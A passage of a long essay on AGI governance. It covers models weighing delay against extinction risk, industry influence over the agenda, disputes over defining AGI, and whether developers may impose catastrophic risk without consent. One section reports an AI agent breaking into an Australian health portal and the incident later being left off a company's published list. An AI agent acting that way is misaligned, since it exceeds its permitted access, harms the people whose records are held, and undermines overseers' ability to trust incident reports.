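If people are more risk-averse, they should accept much less risk. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, each doubling of income adds only half as much well-being as the last, so people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. At 3, they should accept a risk of about 2%. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

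Jones also worked out the largest one-time risk worth taking for a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year, with and without a halving of death rates:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | AI only makes people richer | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 3, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 2.6%, because money can make people better off only up to a limit. Longer life has no such limit in the model, and it also compensates people directly for the risk of death, so the figures in the last column are much higher. Someone who expects AGI to bring mainly cheaper goods should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if they agree about everything else.

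Jones's calculations also suggest that concern for future people can favour taking more risk. If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves death rates, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live twice as long. But this result assumes a choice between using AI now and never using it. If people can launch it in 20 years instead, later generations still get their longer lives, and only those who die in the meantime miss that benefit.

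### Paying for safety

Delay is only one way to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

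How much is worth spending on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which people could eliminate, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. He then ran the calculation ten million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs, it was best to spend at least 1%, which is about $850 a year for each American.

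In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Those shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP is right. Still, he gives no weight to future generations and starts from a risk well below most published estimates. His argument should therefore appeal to people who find Bostrom's person-affecting view convincing and consider talk of trillions of future lives fanciful.

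Jones's argument is also compatible with Bostrom's. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would fall from nine years to four if more money let safety research remove 50% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to 3.4%. If the research worked, people alive today would get the benefits sooner and more safely, so they have good reason to fund it before they argue about dates.

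### Gan's pacing model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model of pacing around that uncertainty. A regulator promises both a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month and a deadline, under which no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. The regulator has to make the rules without knowing how productive safety research will be.

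In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Danger comes both from running the current AI system and from moving to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system by the same proportion.

In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if researchers had learned nothing about safety. They would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet the ceiling. That would take 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. They would have 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12. If research were half as productive, the same work would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

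Gan describes a plan that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its systems at the original speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose all the value of the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years.

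These percentages follow from the scenario and do not measure real AI systems. The 75%, the 18 months and the length of the rival's delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the group's judgement that strict oversight would cut the risk to 40%, and from his own assumption that such oversight works like a 12-month pause. He calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The model also assumes that regulators can measure the danger and that companies obey the rules.

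The model is more useful for showing what the regulator needs to find out. If she could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, the plan of this kind that takes the least from customers would reduce their services over five years by 4.1% instead of 13%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would spend longer with each risky system. In that case, one rule that Gan tests, which sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

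Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. With his standard assumptions, a year-long pause works best right at the start, because the early systems are the safest to live with and what researchers learn from them protects people from all later ones. A later pause is better only if stronger systems make safety research much more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. Even then, in the case Gan works out, waiting for the best moment lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

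The 13% figure is also incomplete, because Gan counts the value of services to customers but not the deaths that earlier cures might have prevented. Someone who accepts Bostrom's hopes for medicine would think people lose far more than that from a year's delay, while someone who expects AGI mainly to write software might think 13% is about right.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts that nobody can settle yet, such as whether AGI could cure ageing, whether poor people would get the cure, and how fast safety research reduces the danger. Others are about values, such as whether people who may never be born should count, and how much priority the old and the sick deserve.

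How much weight to give risk aversion is partly an empirical question and partly a moral one. Economists can measure how much people will pay to avoid small dangers, which is roughly how governments arrive at figures like $10 million for the value of a life. Whether a government should apply those preferences to the possible death of everyone is a moral question. Jones points out that his calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people feel the two are different.

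The facts also affect how much the values matter. The table below uses Bostrom's formula for people alive today and the impersonal rule described earlier, again with an invented 0.1% yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity. The AI risk starts at 50%.

| Share of risk removed each year | Best delay if only people alive today count | Best delay if all possible people count |
|---|---|---|
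| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If safety research is very productive, people who disagree about whether future generations should count can nearly agree on when to launch AGI. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, those who count only people alive today would launch now, while those who also count future generations would wait until long after everyone now alive had died.

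## Whose interests set the agenda?

Many of the people whose estimates are used to weigh the danger of AGI against the drawbacks of delaying it stand to gain or lose from the result. Amodei, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, runs a company that sells AI. Somebody has also already chosen to focus on delay and danger rather than wages or surveillance. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up and in what terms, as distinct from influence over what they decide.

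### How an issue reaches the agenda

Companies can propose rules for themselves. On 29 September 2026, about 20 executives and investors signed a "morally binding" commitment over lunch at the White House. The commitment, as technology-policy writer James Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recommends internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports. The day before the lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had taken suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to create a standards body that would decide, among other things,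 how companies report incidents.

It matters who writes the rules for reporting AI incidents, because a company that defines which incidents are reportable can make it permissible to leave some out. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, the company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off a list of incidents that it published with its own reporting protocol. The omission may have been an oversight.

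Companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, spent about $26 million. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, two former members of Congress set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, with a target of $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. These figures predate the main campaign season, so they probably understate what both sides went on to spend. Industry and safety groups are not separate camps, since one of the largest known donors to the safety side is an AI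 company.

Philanthropists pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk and for some of the people who advise on it. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had paid, through an intermediary, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows fill a gap left when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Even if they are honest and well informed, they can tilt the agenda, because the donor chooses which kind of expertise senators have close at hand.

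Treating AI as a matter of national security brings in different officials. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes advanced AI as a source of strength that also raises new security concerns. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The director of national intelligence leads the federal task force on AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and Trump has said that the Justice Department and the FBI will handle regulatory issues. These officials understand espionage and hacking, but they have less reason to ask how AI affects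 call-centre workers or people whom a program has turned down for a loan.

Academic fields influence the agenda more slowly, through the people they train and the questions they treat as serious. One researcher compared 81 academic articles and books on the ethics of AGI, collected in 2019 from an engineering database and a philosophy database. Technical and philosophical authors both treated existential risk as the central problem, but they differed about who should govern AGI. The technical authors leaned towards giving authority to technical experts, and some feared that public anxiety would push politicians into short-sighted decisions. The philosophical authors leaned towards democratic deliberation, and some doubted that anyone could be an expert on a machine that nobody had built.

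Engineers who recommend government by engineers have an obvious interest in it, though they may be right that legislators know too little. The comparison between the two groups of works is suggestive but fairly weak, because one person did all the coding and had predicted this result. Works were also grouped by the database they appeared in rather than by their author's training, so the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is quoted on both sides. The collection also predates ChatGPT.

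### The power to define AGI

Whoever defines "AGI" controls when any contract, threshold or legal duty that depends on the word takes effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a procedure for examining definitions before a government adopts them. The procedure involves scoring each definition on five criteria and then establishing who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

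Aguilera Briones tried the procedure on the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only for definitions based on task performance. It failed for those that require a set level of both skill and breadth, those that test the whole range of human mental abilities, and those that measure how efficiently a system learns something new. For definitions based on replacing human labour, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so some of these results may well have changed, but better systems will not necessarily make the definitions agree, because they measure different things. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether other people would score them the same way.

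The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, shows what can depend on the word. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI would decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to its technology would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The companies have since rewritten the terms twice:

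| Terms announced | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to verification by an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods if AGI comes before the end of 2030 |
| April 2026 | The published terms do not mention the question | None of the published payments or licence dates |

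On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, according to a history of the clause by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, but Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents do not explain the change or settle whether the expert panel still has a role.

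At a briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake. The published 2026 terms attached neither consequence to a declaration. Even two companies with excellent lawyers had ended up relying on calendar dates, which are much harder to dispute than whether AGI has been reached. A statute that used the term "AGI" would invite the same dispute, and the people bound by it could not renegotiate it among themselves.

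Governments can also use the power to define. On the day of the White House lunch, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella explains that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter meets that definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser also had 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

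The order doesn't change the technology, but it makes a dangerous category of it harder to talk about, whether or not anyone intended this. Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban in December. If federal documents use that word even for spam filters, the proposal sounds absurd, and its supporters have to find another name for what they fear. Governor Newsom has told California's agencies to keep the old term.

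### Does talk of AGI serve the people who build it?

In a 2023 editorial in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, asked whose interests set the safety agenda. They observed that large AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, while saying they were investing heavily in AI safety. Their main complaint was that if safety means making a model do what its developer intends, engineers can work on it inside the company and nobody has to ask whether the developer should have that much power. Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the system together with the people and institutions around it.

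*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype is short-lived because a company promises a product and customers soon find out whether it works. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise while companies are asking investors for money. The promise is also vague enough to survive many disappointments, whereas a drug such as insulin has one job and can visibly fail at it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital thrives on this uncertainty, and that talk of saving humanity lets investors present an extreme gamble as a duty. On this account, regulation comes to look obsolete and private companies come to look like the natural stewards of the future.

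The White House commitment fits that description well, since it left the companies to audit themselves, but other evidence fits less well. *Deep Hype* describes AGI as technically infeasible. That claim was bold in 2025 and is very hard to defend now that OpenAI's president says the company has built it and the debate has shifted to what counts as AGI. AI systems have since fulfilled some of the promises that nobody could check when they were made.

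The theory also groups "cyberlibertarians", who think free markets and technology will liberate people if governments don't interfere, with longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, in one political programme. But the two groups funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the manifesto that *Deep Hype* uses as its example of cyberlibertarianism, funded the group that fights regulation, while people worried about the long-term future mostly supported the other side. Both may benefit from the belief that AGI is coming, but they want different rules.

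Some of the evidence that critics use is ambiguous. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to risks, including existential ones, while seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, so Anthropic would have had to print these warnings if it believed them, even if a cynic would say they also made its product sound worth buying. Deep hype would look much the same from outside whether the promises were true or false, so critics can use the theory to explain why people talk about AGI, but not to establish whether those people are right.

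### Does AGI risk distract from present harms?

A more specific charge is that talk of catastrophe draws effort away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes a newspaper's complaint that existential risk from AI was "purely hypothetical". The charge could be about public attention, money or legislation, and the evidence differs for each.

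The best evidence concerns attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

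Frightening headlines about AI catastrophe raised the belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment gave some evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, as those who had done so rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051), and in the larger third experiment the difference was small and in the other direction. In the first experiment, catastrophe headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms.

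Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. But it covers only what people say shortly after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have other effects. More importantly, a participant can rate every danger highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure grants or laws, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence about individuals that does not settle the question of funding and regulatory attention.

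The little evidence available does not show that funding for work on AI's present harms collapsed after existential risk became a prominent public topic in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, who worked on the gender-classification audits. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. However, these donors may have decided before the spring, and nobody knows what they would have given if existential risk had not become prominent. Funding for present harms can also grow while its share of the total shrinks. The cuts inside companies that Lazar and Nelson noticed are consistent with a shift away from present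 harms, but firms were cutting all sorts of staff at the time.

Policy so far gives mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risks displaces attention to other harms. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British summit on AI safety, which opened two days after he signed it, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. California's SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, so it does not cover a program that rejects qualified job applicants. But Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53, which suggests that one legislature can address both kinds of harm. Showing that one bill displaced another would require tracing what happened in committee, and I know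 of no study that does this for AI.

The distinction between present and future harm is also getting harder to draw. When an AI agent breaks into a health service's website, the people whose records the service holds have an immediate problem, and researchers who fear loss of control have new evidence. Even if concern about future harm does distract from present harm, whether that is bad depends on how large the two dangers are. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction will be glad if legislators spend less time on fake pornography and more on preventing extinction. So people who disagree about the risks will keep disagreeing about whether anyone is being distracted from what matters.

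### Who is missing?

Both sides of the dispute about delay appeal to the interests of poor people, arguing either that they need AI's medicines soonest or that they are least able to survive its disasters. Few poor people, or their governments, have had much part in framing the question. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reviewed seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all of them rich, took part in every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

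Aguilera Briones describes such countries as "definition-takers", which regulate and buy AI according to thresholds that they did not write and cannot revise. Nineteen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. These figures measure money, not influence, but governments with few laboratories and specialists will find it hard to challenge a test written elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft could change their definition of AGI when they no longer wanted it, but a country that had copied it into law would have had no part in their negotiations.

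Shared definitions are useful because they let countries accept one another's safety tests and spare small states the expense of writing standards. Aguilera Briones accepts this, but asks that a country have enough expertise to dispute an imported definition, certify systems by criteria it can defend, and refuse a later revision. This falls short of independence and is cheaper than building data centres, though a small ministry might still struggle to do it while its best engineers take jobs abroad.

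Görgen complains that governments of the global South watched the September agreements "from the sidelines". A lunch between an American president and the heads of mostly American companies is weak evidence of that, because no foreign government would expect an invitation. Australia is a better example because it learned of an attack on its own health service weeks after the company did, despite being rich, well governed and an American ally. A poorer country with fewer security researchers might never have learned of it.

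Exclusion can change what is on the agenda as well as how fair it is. A government whose hospitals lack doctors may care less about when superintelligence arrives than about whether it can afford today's AI models, or whether they work in its country's languages. These questions also concern AI's future, but models of optimal delay seldom include them.

### What does a conflict of interest prove?

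Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Companies want customers and light regulation, or heavy regulation that their rivals cannot afford. Safety organisations raise money by warning of danger, and critics of hype build careers on exposing it. Aguilera Briones admits to having a professional interest in governments taking the paper's advice.

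A speaker's interests don't refute an argument that people can check, because it is as good as its premises, whoever makes it. If Amodei says that a six-month delay lets researchers study better models, anyone can examine the reasoning. Interests matter when listeners have to take someone's word. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous, and an independent inspector would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. If she raises the alarm, the chance of danger rises to about 69%. Now suppose the developer would raise the alarm just as often for a dangerous model, but 60% of the time for a harmless one, because alarming models attract investors. If the developer raises the alarm, the chance of danger is only about 27%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the developer's warning is weaker evidence, even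 when it is sincere. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from a company that wants to release a model on schedule.

Much of what people need to know about frontier AI is of this second kind, since the evidence is inside the companies. That is why interests matter in deciding who should judge. Aguilera Briones compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it. Even if the standard were technically excellent, the public would have good reason to want someone else to certify the results. The developers know the most and should be heard, but they should not decide what counts as an incident, whether one has happened, and who is told. Moving those decisions to a government does not by itself remove the problem, because a government can have its own interest in the technology. The administration that received the companies at lunch had also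 ordered its agencies to rename the technology to celebrate it.

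## May some people expose everyone to a risk without their consent?

A developer who accepts a 10% chance of global catastrophe imposes that risk on about eight billion other people. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares this to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, and any sane passenger would say no. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But even if a gamble is worth taking, the driver may have no right to take it without the passengers' consent.

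The one precedent for a gamble of this size is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Manhattan Project scientists had not completely ruled out that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". Nobody asked the rest of the world, which did not know about the test. People do know about AGI, and some have refused to accept the risk. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

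### Why can't everyone have a veto?

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, but we cannot require a developer to get everybody's consent simply by applying the same rule to all risks. Hansson (2004) explains why in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Under that rule, you could stop me from driving in your town because I might run you over, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke might make me ill. We would end up with "a society of stalemates". In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about moral principles that do not let us weigh one person's losses against other people's gains. If we applied them to ordinary risky conduct, we could do nothing.

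We could limit the veto to risks above a certain probability, which would let people drive. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that anyone who believes in strict rights could justify such a limit, because on that view stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. He was right that no exact figure follows from the idea of rights. Still, people can distinguish a 10% chance of death from the much smaller chance that a particular stranger will run them over, even if they can't say exactly where the limit falls.

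Professional risk analysts usually add up the expected benefits and harms to everyone and accept a risk if the total is positive. Hansson objects to this using the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. He also points out that averages are usually defended on the grounds that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, and that this defence fails for a catastrophe large enough to threaten human life.

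### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. He argues that people may override someone's right only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving meets this condition because other drivers and I endanger each other, and we all gain from being able to travel. The risks and benefits we exchange need not be of the same kind. I might live beside a factory whose products only you use, while you live beside one that makes something I need. Requiring the system to be equitable rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society.

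AGI probably does not belong to such a system. A few companies create the risk and everybody bears it. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the engineers at OpenAI. A developer could reply that AGI is part of a larger exchange, in which the farmer also gets vaccines and mobile phones from other people's risky work. That is a reasonable defence of a data centre's pollution, but extinction would end the exchange, so nobody could compensate the farmer afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky activities. Developers could pay compensation for extinction only in advance.

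Hansson also asks whether the risk works to each person's advantage. Bostrom's calculation that AGI could lengthen the average life, even at a high risk of extinction, does not answer that question. The answer also depends on the alternative. AGI might leave the farmer better off than she would be without it, but worse off than if developers had spent five more years making it safe. If a safer plan would bring her almost the same benefits, it is hard to see how rushing works to her advantage.

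She also needs a fair share of the gains. A plan that made shareholders very rich and gave her slightly cheaper medicine would fail this condition even if it left her better off overall. Of all the conditions, this is the one governments and companies could do most to meet without making the technology safer, for example by guaranteeing access to new treatments.

Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it leaves a lot to judgement, but it requires a developer to justify exposing this particular farmer to the risk, not just to argue that the risk is acceptable in general. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise argues that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. No company has shown this yet, so by Hansson's standard none has justified building AGI, although a slower programme that shared its gains might meet it.

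### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards?

Contractualism, a moral theory developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires us to justify our actions to each person. An action is right if it follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, and we may not add together small objections from different people. If we must choose between saving Ann's life and sparing other people a mild headache, we should save Ann, however many other people there are.

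Contractualists disagree about how to judge policies that impose risk. Some judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view), and others by the complaints of whoever is eventually harmed (the "ex post" view). Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) sets out this example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* in order to criticise the view.

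In one thought experiment, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save them all but will leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Rüger supposes full health is worth 10 points, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine then gives each child an expected 9.99 points, compared with 8 for the other. Frick would choose the risky vaccine, because we could tell every child that we did what was best for her given what we knew. Someone who takes the ex post view would choose the vaccine that paralyses, because a child who dies from the risky vaccine ends up 8 points worse off than she would have been with the other, while no paralysed child ends up more than 2 points worse off than she would have been with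 the risky one.

An AGI catastrophe would strike people together, so its risk resembles that of a hypothetical vaccine with a 99.9% chance of working for all children and a 0.1% chance of failing for all of them.

| Vaccine | Each child's prospects | Deaths | Largest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain paralysis of one leg | 8 | None | 2 points |
| Separate risks of death | 9.99 | About 1,000 | 8 points |
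| One shared risk of death | 9.99 | 99.9% chance of none, 0.1% chance of a million | Probably none, but possibly 8 points for every child |

On the ex ante view, the shared risk is exactly as acceptable as the separate ones. On the ex post view, the answer depends on which complaints we count. If we count only the complaints that people will probably have, the shared risk looks best, because there will almost certainly be none. We would then refuse to let 1,000 children die but agree to risk the lives of all million. If we count every possible complaint, we must reject the shared risk, but also driving. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a similar dilemma for public policy in general, where the ex post view makes most policies hard to justify and the ex ante view is hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

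Many of us would think a risk of losing all the children at once is worse than separate risks with the same expected number of deaths, because if it happened, nobody would be left. Contractualists consider people one at a time and exclude impersonal reasons, so both views have trouble explaining why this matters.

Rüger also objects that the ex ante view lets ignorance make a policy permissible. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages and lets you choose whether he kills one, Zeta, or disfigures the other 25, which would lower each of their lives from 10 points to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. Now suppose the hostages are in opaque boxes, so nobody knows who is in the box he would shoot. The killing gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of death, an average loss of 0.38 points, while the disfigurement gives each an average loss of 0.48. On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill,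 although only your knowledge of who is in which box has changed.

The same problem could arise with AGI. A company could say that the gamble was in everybody's interest only if it had never studied who would lose from its technology. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would take more resources than we can reasonably be expected to spend, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would struggle to claim. Suikkanen, another philosopher, proposes counting both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live under. That seems closer to how most of us think, though we would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

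### What if most people would gain?

A developer could reply that most people would accept the gamble if they understood it, because they can expect to gain. Suppose launching AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it goes well, some people live another 60 years instead of 40, and the rest still live another 40. Launching raises the remaining life expectancy of those who benefit to 54 years and lowers everyone else's to 36.

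By Hansson's criterion, the people who get nothing can object, because they lose four expected years for someone else's benefit. A simple ex ante contractualist would launch anyway, because she follows the strongest individual claim, and the people who benefit would lose 14 years if she refused. She never adds claims together, so she would launch even if only one person stood to benefit and billions of others each lost four years, which nobody should accept. She could avoid this conclusion by giving complaints about being put in danger more weight than complaints about missing a benefit, but then she is relying on something close to Hansson's right.

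Even a gamble that improved everyone's prospects would not automatically be permissible. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison is entitled to refuse an operation that would probably help her. People also differ in how much risk they will take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that if developers accepted a 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A developer with a high Faust parameter imposes a tolerance for risk on people who don't share it.

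People who want AGI could make the opposite complaint, that the cautious are condemning them to die of diseases it might cure. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Nordmann mocked almost exactly this argument in 2007. It assumes that the AI would have worked, and it overlooks that building AGI exposes people to a new danger, while not building it leaves them with the illnesses they already had. We don't call a drug company a murderer for abandoning a promising compound, and we would not let it test the compound on the whole population even if people were dying in the meantime.

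The complaint is stronger against a government that stops other people from building AGI, because it prevents willing patients from seeking a cure. But patients' freedom to risk their own lives does not normally include risking everybody else's.

### Someone else would build it

Developers often say that holding back is pointless because a rival would go ahead. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that rich organisations with poor motives are already pursuing AGI and will carry on more or less unhindered, so developers with better intentions should not hold back too much. Bostrom similarly warns that a pause could shift the work to less scrupulous people.

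This argument is sometimes right, but it requires more than a reckless rival. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if a careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a probability q of building AGI first, with a risk of a. Otherwise the rival builds it first, with a risk of b. Joining reduces the danger only if

qa + (1 − q)b < r

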